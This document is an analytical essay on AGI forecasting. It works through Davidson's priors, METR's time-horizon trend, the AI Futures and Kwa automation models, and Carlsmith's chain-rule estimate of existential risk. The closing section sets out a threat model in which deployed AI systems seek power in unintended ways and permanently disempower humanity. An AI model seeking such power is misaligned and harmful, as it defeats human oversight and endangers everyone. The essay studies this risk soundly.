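Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, or in the computing power behind the largest systems, instead of as a year. He expected both to keep growing rapidly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials. With his central choice of first-trial probability, the chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, was 4% counting years, 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computing power. A higher first-trial probability and a start date of 2000 raised these to 12%, 25% and 28%.

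His overall estimate gave each way of counting an initial weight of 30% and left 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. It put the probability of AGI at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, with a range of 1% to 18% for 2036. Under his demanding definition, AGI must be able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

### How much the reference class decides

An obvious objection is that the answer depends on the first-trial probability, which depends on what the forecaster chooses to compare AGI with. Davidson's comparisons include ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. From these he chose a first-year probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Someone who classes AGI with powered flight will choose a higher number than someone who classes it with perpetual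 motion, and there is no rule for deciding which class is right.

Davidson accepts most of this. He calls the choice of reference classes highly subjective, says he set the weights by intuition, and expects other people to get different results. But he argues that the framework still limits what a person can reasonably say. He thinks it would be hard to justify a first-year chance above 1 in 50 or below 1 in 3,000. Under the formula above, those limits give a chance of between 0.3% and 8% over the next ten years. That range is wide but excludes 50%, so a forecaster who gives 50% has to justify it with something specific about AI.

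Another complaint is that research isn't a series of identical lottery draws. Davidson replies that it doesn't need to be, because the formula amounts to a spread of beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. He found that other ways of describing such beliefs gave similar answers from similar inputs.

The method's more serious limitation is that it deliberately ignores what AI can do. It would give the same answer whether today's best system could write a working program or only play draughts. Davidson meant forecasters to start from the result and update it on other evidence. Suppose a forecaster starts at 8%, or odds of about 1 to 11.5, and judges the progress since 2021 to be five times as likely if AGI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't. The odds become 5 to 11.5, or about 30%. Most of the disagreement about AGI dates is over how large that multiplier should be.

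### How METR measures a time horizon

The trend that forecasters use most is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. Where nobody succeeded, it estimates the length. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the task's length t, which can be written as

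chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a 12-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take a person 12 hours, though the model itself may finish them in minutes.

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the landmarks: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On a chart where each step up the axis multiplies the horizon by the same amount, such points lie roughly on a straight line. If the line continues, the time needed to reach any target is

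time to target = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

To reach 2,000 hours, about one working year, a 12-hour horizon has to grow 167-fold, which is 7.4 doublings. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes only 3.8 doublings. In its January update, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) found doubling times of 89, 131 or 196 days, depending on whether the fit starts in 2024, 2023 or 2019.

| Target, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
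|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |

These dates look more exact than they are, because they depend on the doubling time, the starting value, the success rate, the shape of the trend and the choice of target, all of which are in serious doubt.

### Which doubling time to use

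An 89-day doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 17 every year, while a 196-day doubling time multiplies it by less than 4. Starting the fit in 2024 makes sense if something changed around then. Something probably did, because companies began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason through problems at length. OpenAI's first such model was o1. But a late start leaves fewer models to fit, so a few lucky results can change the slope. METR's January update re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier estimates, partly because some were no longer available. The trend also varied with the mix of tasks.

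Human completion time may also be a misleading scale for task difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every tenfold increase in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

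The recent growth doesn't seem to be an artifact of the easy stretch of the scale, because the horizon grew faster after models had passed it. The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, mostly within the easy stretch, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Opus 4.6, beyond it. Fithian's correction therefore makes the speed-up look larger.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two forecasters at the AI Futures Project shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Both figures are close to METR's 131 days, and they seem more reasonable than the fastest version of the trend, 89 days, for a forecast that runs several years ahead.

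The lines are already far enough apart to compare with later estimates. At the start of December 2026, the horizons on them are roughly 120, 58 and 35 hours. Naam reproduces Benjamin Todd's estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that refers to 50% success, it fits the slowest line. But Todd inferred the figure from Anthropic's internal capability index, and Anthropic has stronger models that it hasn't released.

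### An uncertain starting point

The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is a rough estimate. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally, and Lee quotes her colleague David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

METR has too few long tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. With few failures on the longest tasks, METR can rule out a horizon of 3 hours much more easily than one of 50 hours. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest. METR regards any horizon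 above 16 hours measured on that suite as unreliable.

The formula is fairly insensitive to the starting value, because a twofold error shifts the date by only one doubling time. At 131 days per doubling, starting from 5.3 hours puts the one-year target in March 2029, and starting from 66 hours puts it in November 2027. That 16-month gap is smaller than the 26-month gap between the dates produced by METR's fastest and slowest doubling times.

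*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how errors in human completion times affect METR's results. METR counts only successful human attempts, and counting the failures as well raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the human times were off by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of growth at 131 days per doubling. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short and the true trend is steeper.

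METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The longer tasks should extend the range of what METR can measure, but only for a while. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and someone has to spend weeks or months on a very long task to measure its length.

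### Half the time, or four times in five

METR published a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model. Marcus then objected in May, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that succeeding half the time is a low standard for most work. At 80% success, the horizon was about 4 hours, according to Naam.

METR's curve shows how much a higher success threshold delays a forecast. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, then b equals 1 and the model reaches 99% success only on tasks 1/99 as long as its 50% horizon. For Mythos that would be about 10 minutes. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds two doublings to any forecast, or almost nine months at 131 days each. Requiring 99% instead of 50% adds 6.6 doublings, or nearly two and a half years. The 99% figures are speculative because they depend on the curve keeping its shape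 near certainty, where, as Marcus points out, there are no data.

Some work needs more reliability than other work. If tests can check a program, a company can run the model several times and keep the version that passes, so 50% reliability may be good enough. But even 80% is poor when a mistake in a research plan takes months to show up.

The 80% horizon does have a practical advantage in that it is probably the better-measured starting point. Marcus observed that METR's tasks still had plenty of room at that level after Mythos had nearly exhausted them at 50%. The gap between the two horizons should stay constant on the chart if b doesn't change. In the discussion around *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the faster trend, participants noted that the gap had recently widened after years of the two horizons moving in step. Some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% estimates.

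### A straight line or a curve

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the next doubling instead takes 131 days and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in January 2028, eight months earlier than on the straight line. At that rate, infinitely many doublings take only 131 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in September 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in October 2029.

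An infinite horizon can be read as meaning that the model does at least as well as people on tasks of any length. People who can run a one-year project probably need few new skills to run a two-year one, so later doublings of the horizon may be easier. Progress would also speed up if AI did more of the research.

In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa warns against relying on this bend. He found that changing only the setting that controls it in the AI Futures Project's model could move the date of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is "too poorly defined" to determine the setting, which is a good reason to distrust any precise date that depends on that setting.

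The best evidence for an upward bend is METR's November report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Naam says that about five points on a similar public index have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. If the same holds for Anthropic's index, the horizon's doubling time for the company's models has nearly halved.

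Naam offers other explanations for the acceleration. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs accounts for much of it, and adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. A faster year at one company also doesn't show that each future doubling will be shorter than the last.

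The trend could also slow. In Kwa's model, the computing power available for AI research grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. If horizons depend on computing power, this slowdown could delay a trend line that would otherwise reach the target in 2030, but not one that would reach it in 2027.

### Whether a long enough horizon is AGI

METR's trend covers software and related technical work, so a 2,000-hour horizon would not by itself satisfy any of the main definitions of AGI. Forecasters have to decide what task length would be enough, and they change their minds. In the spring, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If his four-month doubling time stays constant, that change alone brings the projected date forward by about six months, even though no measured horizon had changed.

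It is also unclear how well a benchmark horizon predicts performance on ordinary work. Lee points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, while real jobs involve other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. For its November update, METR tested models on some work of this sort. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. But METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish, so forecasters may have no trend line to extend for the abilities that separate a good programmer from AGI.

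In Naam's comparison, the 80% horizon on real tasks that employees gave to AI was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers. A specialist who knows the project might work up to ten times as fast, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company.

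A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The next table extends both 80% horizons to one working year, using the doubling times from METR's 50% trend.

| Starting point, at 80% success | Doublings to 2,000 hours | 89 days | 131 days | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, 4 hours in early 2026 | 9.0 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Around the start of 2031 |
| OpenAI's own work, 16 minutes in October 2026 | 12.9 | Late 2029 | Mid-2031 | Autumn 2033 |

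If the gap stays at 33 times, real work lags the benchmark by only about two years. Naam expects the gap to grow. He argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, even the dates in the bottom row are too early. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, but knowing the doubling time on real work would help forecasters more than having more precise benchmark results.

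### From a date to a probability

Turning a trend line's date into a probability takes at least two more judgements. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the horizon reaches one working year by the end of 2030, and a 40% chance that AI with such a horizon would be AGI or become AGI by then. Multiplying these gives 24%. For the remaining 76%, where the trend fails or the target turns out to be too easy, the forecaster might fall back on Laplace's rule, which gives 4/75, or about 5%, for the next four years. This adds about 4 percentage points, for a total of about 28%.

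If the forecaster becomes certain that the horizon will reach a working year by the deadline, the total rises to 43%. If they keep that probability at 60% but give only a 10% chance that such a horizon amounts to AGI, the total falls to 11%.

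## Simulating the automation of AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend line assume that progress will continue at its past pace. If AI speeds up AI research, the pace will change as the AI improves, and the forecast date will be wrong. For example, a milestone that is three years away at the historical pace is 18 months away if AI has already doubled that pace and the speed-up stays constant. If the speed-up itself doubles every year from now on, the milestone is about a year away. Forecasters who expect this feedback simulate it, which requires estimating how much AI helps research and how much research improves AI.

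### The first models

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI that transforms the world. The comparisons ranged from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, roughly 10²⁴ operations, to everything that animal nervous systems have computed over evolutionary history, roughly 10⁴¹. She then projected when a developer could afford each amount, given cheaper hardware, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date for such AI was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. Her projections for hardware, budgets and algorithms followed fixed curves, so they did not include AI speeding up its own development.

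Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his simulation, AI gradually takes over tasks in the economy and in research on chips and algorithms, which speeds up the next improvement in AI. He estimated that it would take about three years to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The AI Futures Project built the same loop into its models but focused on research inside the leading AI company.

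### titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The project released its first timeline model alongside AI 2027 in April 2025. One of its two methods extrapolated METR's time horizon trend and gave a lot of weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. In June, titotal examined the model and its code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*.

One objection was that the starting point barely matters on such a curve. If the first doubling takes D months, n doublings take

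10D × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

With D at four months, 20 doublings take 35 months and 40 take 39. An AI with a horizon a million times shorter would reach the target only about four months later, so the measured horizon, supposedly the main evidence, barely affects the forecast. titotal also found that the curve fitted past data poorly and that a chart the authors shared did not match the curve in their code. In the second method, the code used the authors' own guess instead of the curve they had fitted to benchmark scores.

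Eli Lifland, the model's main author, accepted several of the errors, and the project corrected its write-up. He defended the accelerating curve on conceptual grounds, arguing that an AI that can do anything a person can do has no maximum task length, so its horizon must become infinite at some point. He also argued that people have to make decisions about AI using somebody's best guess, even when the evidence is weak. titotal objected that readers had mistaken a guess for a tested model. Lifland's conceptual argument is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but it doesn't establish whether each doubling should take 10% less time or 2% less, and the forecast depends heavily on that number.

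### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the earlier one in December 2025, measures an AI's capability by its *effective compute*, the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company triples its computing power and finds algorithms that need only a fifth as much for the same result, its effective compute grows 15-fold.

The forecaster next has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need. In the original version, this meant choosing the time horizon an AC would have and working out how much effective compute would produce it. In August, Lifland and colleagues added two alternatives. One uses the revenue that the leading AI company might have when it gets an AC. The other, which they prefer, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers. A simple version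 assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. These imply 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the AC in May 2028. In this formula, raising the uplift at AC from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by only about four months.

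In the full model, AI takes over coding gradually. The share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so it crosses 100% at a finite level of capability, where AI can do all the coding. Until then, the tasks left to humans limit the overall speed. If AI does 80% of the work instantly and people concentrate on the other 20%, the whole job goes only five times as fast. The AI Futures Model softens this limit slightly by letting extra work on one task partly make up for a shortage on another.

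Faster coding helps little without computers to run the experiments, so the model combines coding labour with the computing power available for research. It multiplies the result by *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning the right things from them. Lifland estimates that a top researcher's taste is worth four times a median researcher's. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and once AI does all the coding, it speeds up research further mainly through better taste.

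Research then makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute and starts the loop again. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, which slows the loop. Since August, the model has also included another delay, the time a company needs to train a new AI before it can benefit from a better algorithm.

### From guesses to a distribution

The model has 33 parameters, and nobody knows the right value for most of them, so each forecaster gives a range of plausible values for each one. In a method called Monte Carlo sampling, a computer picks a random value from each range, simulates the future with those values, records when the AC arrives, and repeats the process many times. If 300 of 1,000 runs produce an AC by the end of 2028, the model's probability of an AC by then is 30%.

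The simple uplift formula can be calculated by hand. The table starts in mid-August 2026 and keeps Kokotajlo's uplift of 20 at AC. His medians are in the middle, and the other values are illustrative.

| Doubling time | Uplift now 1.5 | Uplift now 2 | Uplift now 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | February 2028 | November 2027 | May 2027 |
| 5 months | October 2028 | May 2028 | September 2027 |
| 7 months | September 2029 | February 2029 | March 2028 |

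If all nine combinations are equally likely, there is a 33% chance of an AC by the end of 2027, and the median arrival date is March 2028. If a reliable study then finds that the uplift is already 4, the forecaster *conditions* the model on this new data by keeping only the right-hand column, which moves the median to September 2027.

The 33% reflects the spread of someone's guesses, and running the simulation more times would not improve those guesses. It also doesn't account for the possibility that the formula is wrong. Forecasters usually adjust the result afterwards to allow for that, as Brendan Halstead did.

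### A model with eight parameters

In February 2026 METR published a simpler model by Thomas Kwa, who had found the AI Futures Model very complex and too sensitive to the bend in the time-horizon trend. The parameter that sets the bend can move the forecast date of the AC from 2028 to 2049 because its effect compounds. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the eleventh takes 35% as long as the first, and if each takes 10% more, the eleventh takes 2.6 times as long.

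Kwa's model leaves out the time horizon altogether. Its two equations are

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / CS)^v).

S is software efficiency and S′ is the rate at which it improves. L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the share of AI research that AI can do. People work only on the remaining 1 − f, so automating half the work has the same effect as doubling the staff. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and extra computing power help. β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Each time S doubles, the rest of the equation must grow by a factor of 2^β to keep S growing at the same percentage rate. With β at 0.6, that means 52% more research.

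In the second equation, CS is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the research, and v sets how fast automation proceeds. Automation rises from 50% to 73% when effective compute grows by a factor of e^(1/v).

Kwa's simulation gives a median date of 2032 for 99% automation of AI research, and a rough calculation gives a similar date. Kwa assumed that AI could do between 25% and 50% of the work in January 2026, and that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2. With the midpoints of both ranges, reaching 99% automation takes about a two-million-fold increase in effective compute. If his starting rates held, software efficiency would grow fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute would grow 13-fold a year and reach that level in the second half of 2031. In the simulation, automation speeds up research, but progress is slowed as new ideas become harder to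 find and computing power grows more slowly after 2029.

Kwa also ran a sensitivity analysis, varying one parameter while still sampling the others. Only β and v had a large effect on the date. Automation reached 99% after 2036 only when β and 1/v were both high. The relative importance of labour and computing power had much less effect, because both grow quickly.

Kwa's model has fewer parameters, which makes it easier to see what drives the forecast, but he settled some hard questions by assumption. In his model, AI never does 100% of the work, and research taste isn't a separate skill. He deliberately chose conservative assumptions. He took his parameter values largely from other timeline models and from asking people informally, so his result is only weak independent support for the AI Futures Model. He doubts that anyone can test the model against past data, because AI automated very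 little research before 2025.

### What moved the forecasts

Between December 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates moved for quite different reasons.

| Update | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AC in late 2029 | AC in early 2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | AC in mid-2028 | AC in mid-2030 | New measurements |
| August 2026 | AC in November 2027 | AC in January 2030 | New methods |
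| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

The December change came mostly from switching to a new model. It predicted full automation of coding several years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because it included a smaller speedup from partly automated research.

Most of the April update came from new evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's revised measurements, added three newly tested models, and concluded that the horizon was doubling faster than they had thought. But Kokotajlo's forecast also shifted because he judged that an AC needs a shorter horizon than he had previously assumed. The group also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who expected automation even sooner. They reasoned that if nobody at these companies thought an AC was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact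 that some do must count slightly in its favour.

The project's main news in August was that the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave Kokotajlo similar dates. He chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. The authors acknowledged that they might have subconsciously favored inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried to choose them before looking at the results. Lifland did see the simple uplift model's results before settling his inputs for it. The project also decided in August to leave deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but the authors hadn't thought much about it, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

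Another problem is that nobody has measured uplift well. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest experiment on programmers gave an unreliable signal, probably biased downwards, because a growing number of developers had refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Kokotajlo treats the low end of that study, an uplift of 1.04, as roughly a lower bound. Putting 1.04 into the formula instead of 2 moves the date of the AC from May 2028 to spring 2030.

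At the other extreme, Anthropic staff surveyed in April estimated that AI made them 4 times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as happy to lose its AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in one. Its author thinks this very unlikely.

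In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The uplift minus 1 therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but their forecast implies that the next doubling will take about 20 months. At that slower rate, the uplift would reach 20 in 2033. The value of someone's work isn't the same as coding speed, and people are poor judges of both, but these respondents didn't expect the exponential growth that the formula assumes.

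### METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

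The best-supported part of this is that Anthropic's scores on its capability index have been rising faster. METR's main estimate is 1.9 times the earlier rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that either the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

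Including unreleased models also changes the estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI), Zvi points out that Anthropic's own estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. He says someone who sees only the public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and has otherwise kept its old pace.

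The 80% is much harder to support. METR sets training compute aside, but that still leaves possible causes other than AI, such as better data or a few good ideas. METR also thinks non-AI causes probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and speeding up an employee doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

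Two analyses from earlier in the year explained faster progress without assuming that AI was speeding up AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. These can't easily account for METR's result, since METR's comparison period already included the first reasoning models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers far more productive, but thought other explanations were more plausible, such as Mythos being about five times larger. METR's finding on training compute is evidence against model size explaining the whole year, but one unusually large model could still have made part of the year look better than the underlying trend.

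Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic's redactions cover a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping.

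There is some reason to think that Anthropic had not been exaggerating. METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR said it was plausible that the company's July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

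### Conditioning the model on METR's estimate

Lifland and colleagues used METR's two figures to estimate an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, addition gives 1.8, while splitting the factor of 2 multiplicatively gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The multiplicative method gives speed-ups of 1.2 and 2.4 for the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3.

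A 1.7-fold speed-up in progress takes far more than a 1.7-fold increase in research labour, because progress also depends on computing power. In Kwa's model, with the highest value he allows for α, 0.35, a speed-up of 1.7 takes 1.7^(1/0.35), or about 4.6 times as much labour, and AI would have to do 78% of the research. With a middling α of about 0.21, it takes about 12 times as much labour, and AI would have to do 92%. Yet Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. Unless AI is doing much more of the work than they described, either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

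The AI Futures Model was brought into line with the estimate by keeping only the simulated runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027, three months later. Several simpler methods were also tried.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
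| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

The predicted date of February is so early because of how the model produces a large speed-up. In the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Such an AI would be close to an SAR, but it doesn't seem to match the assistants described to METR. The real speed-up may have a cause the model leaves out, in which case the surviving runs are a poor guide to what happens next. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the predicted date later, because the remaining runs were accelerating less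 steeply.

The filter also treats an uncertain estimate as nearly exact. Before METR's report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more below 4%. Suppose it put the chance of a speed-up of about 1.3 at 30%, and that METR would be three times as likely to report what it did if the true speed-up was 1.7 as if it was 1.3. The fast runs then get a relative weight of at most 4 × 3 = 12, and the slower ones get 30 × 1 = 30. The slower runs should therefore still count for more, but filtering at 1.7 discards them all.

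If METR is right, the speed-up's low probability under the model is evidence against the model. Suppose a reader was 80% confident in the model and thought that, if it was wrong, there was a 20% chance of a speed-up this large. Seeing one would cut the odds that the model is right by a factor of five, from 4:1 to 0.8:1, so the reader's confidence would fall to 44%. Filtering can't make this correction, because it only selects the best runs within the model and doesn't test whether the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in both the model's parameters and its structure, but they called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion.

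In August, Lifland had moved his forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, an adjustment he thought had worked with the AI 2027 model. If METR is right, the biggest mistake this time made the model's dates too late. An allowance for unknown mistakes should widen a forecast towards both earlier and later dates.

The simpler extrapolations, which give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, are probably a better guide than the February date, since they don't depend on a few unusual runs of a model that may be wrong. Most of their dates could be too late because they leave out any further acceleration from automation. The extrapolations also aren't independent of one another, since several rely on data from Anthropic or on its staff's opinions of their own productivity. An error in that material could make several of the dates too early at once.

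## Breaking existential risk into steps

Models of AI progress only forecast up to the point when AI can do AI research or, at most, automate all white-collar work. Whether a catastrophe follows depends on what people do with such AI and whether they can control it. Forecasters often split the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities.

The chain rule of probability makes this legitimate. For three events A, B and C,

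P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The events don't have to be independent, but forecasters must estimate each probability for a world in which all the earlier events have happened, and people find such worlds hard to imagine.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, uses the chain rule to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. It covers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion; make and carry out plans; and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

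The last column below shows what happens to the final answer if only that premise's probability rises by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

| Premise, given all the earlier ones | Probability | Product so far | Final answer with ten more points here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 5.9% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 5.8% |
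| 3. Safe APS systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 6.4% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 5.9% |
| 5. They end up permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

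Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before deployment. He also gave the fifth 40%, because $1 trillion of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, falls far short of the loss of all human power, and governments would probably react to it.

Raising a premise from p to p + 0.1 multiplies the answer by (p + 0.1)/p, so the answer is most sensitive to the least likely premises. No single change in the table raises the answer above 6.4%. Raising all six premises together gives 12.7%, and lowering all six by ten points gives 1.6%. Few people could say with confidence whether their probability for the third premise is 40% or 50%, so the method can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% risk.

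Carlsmith reported that his own low and high values for the premises gave answers from about 1% to about 40%, and that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. He also added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which had changed.

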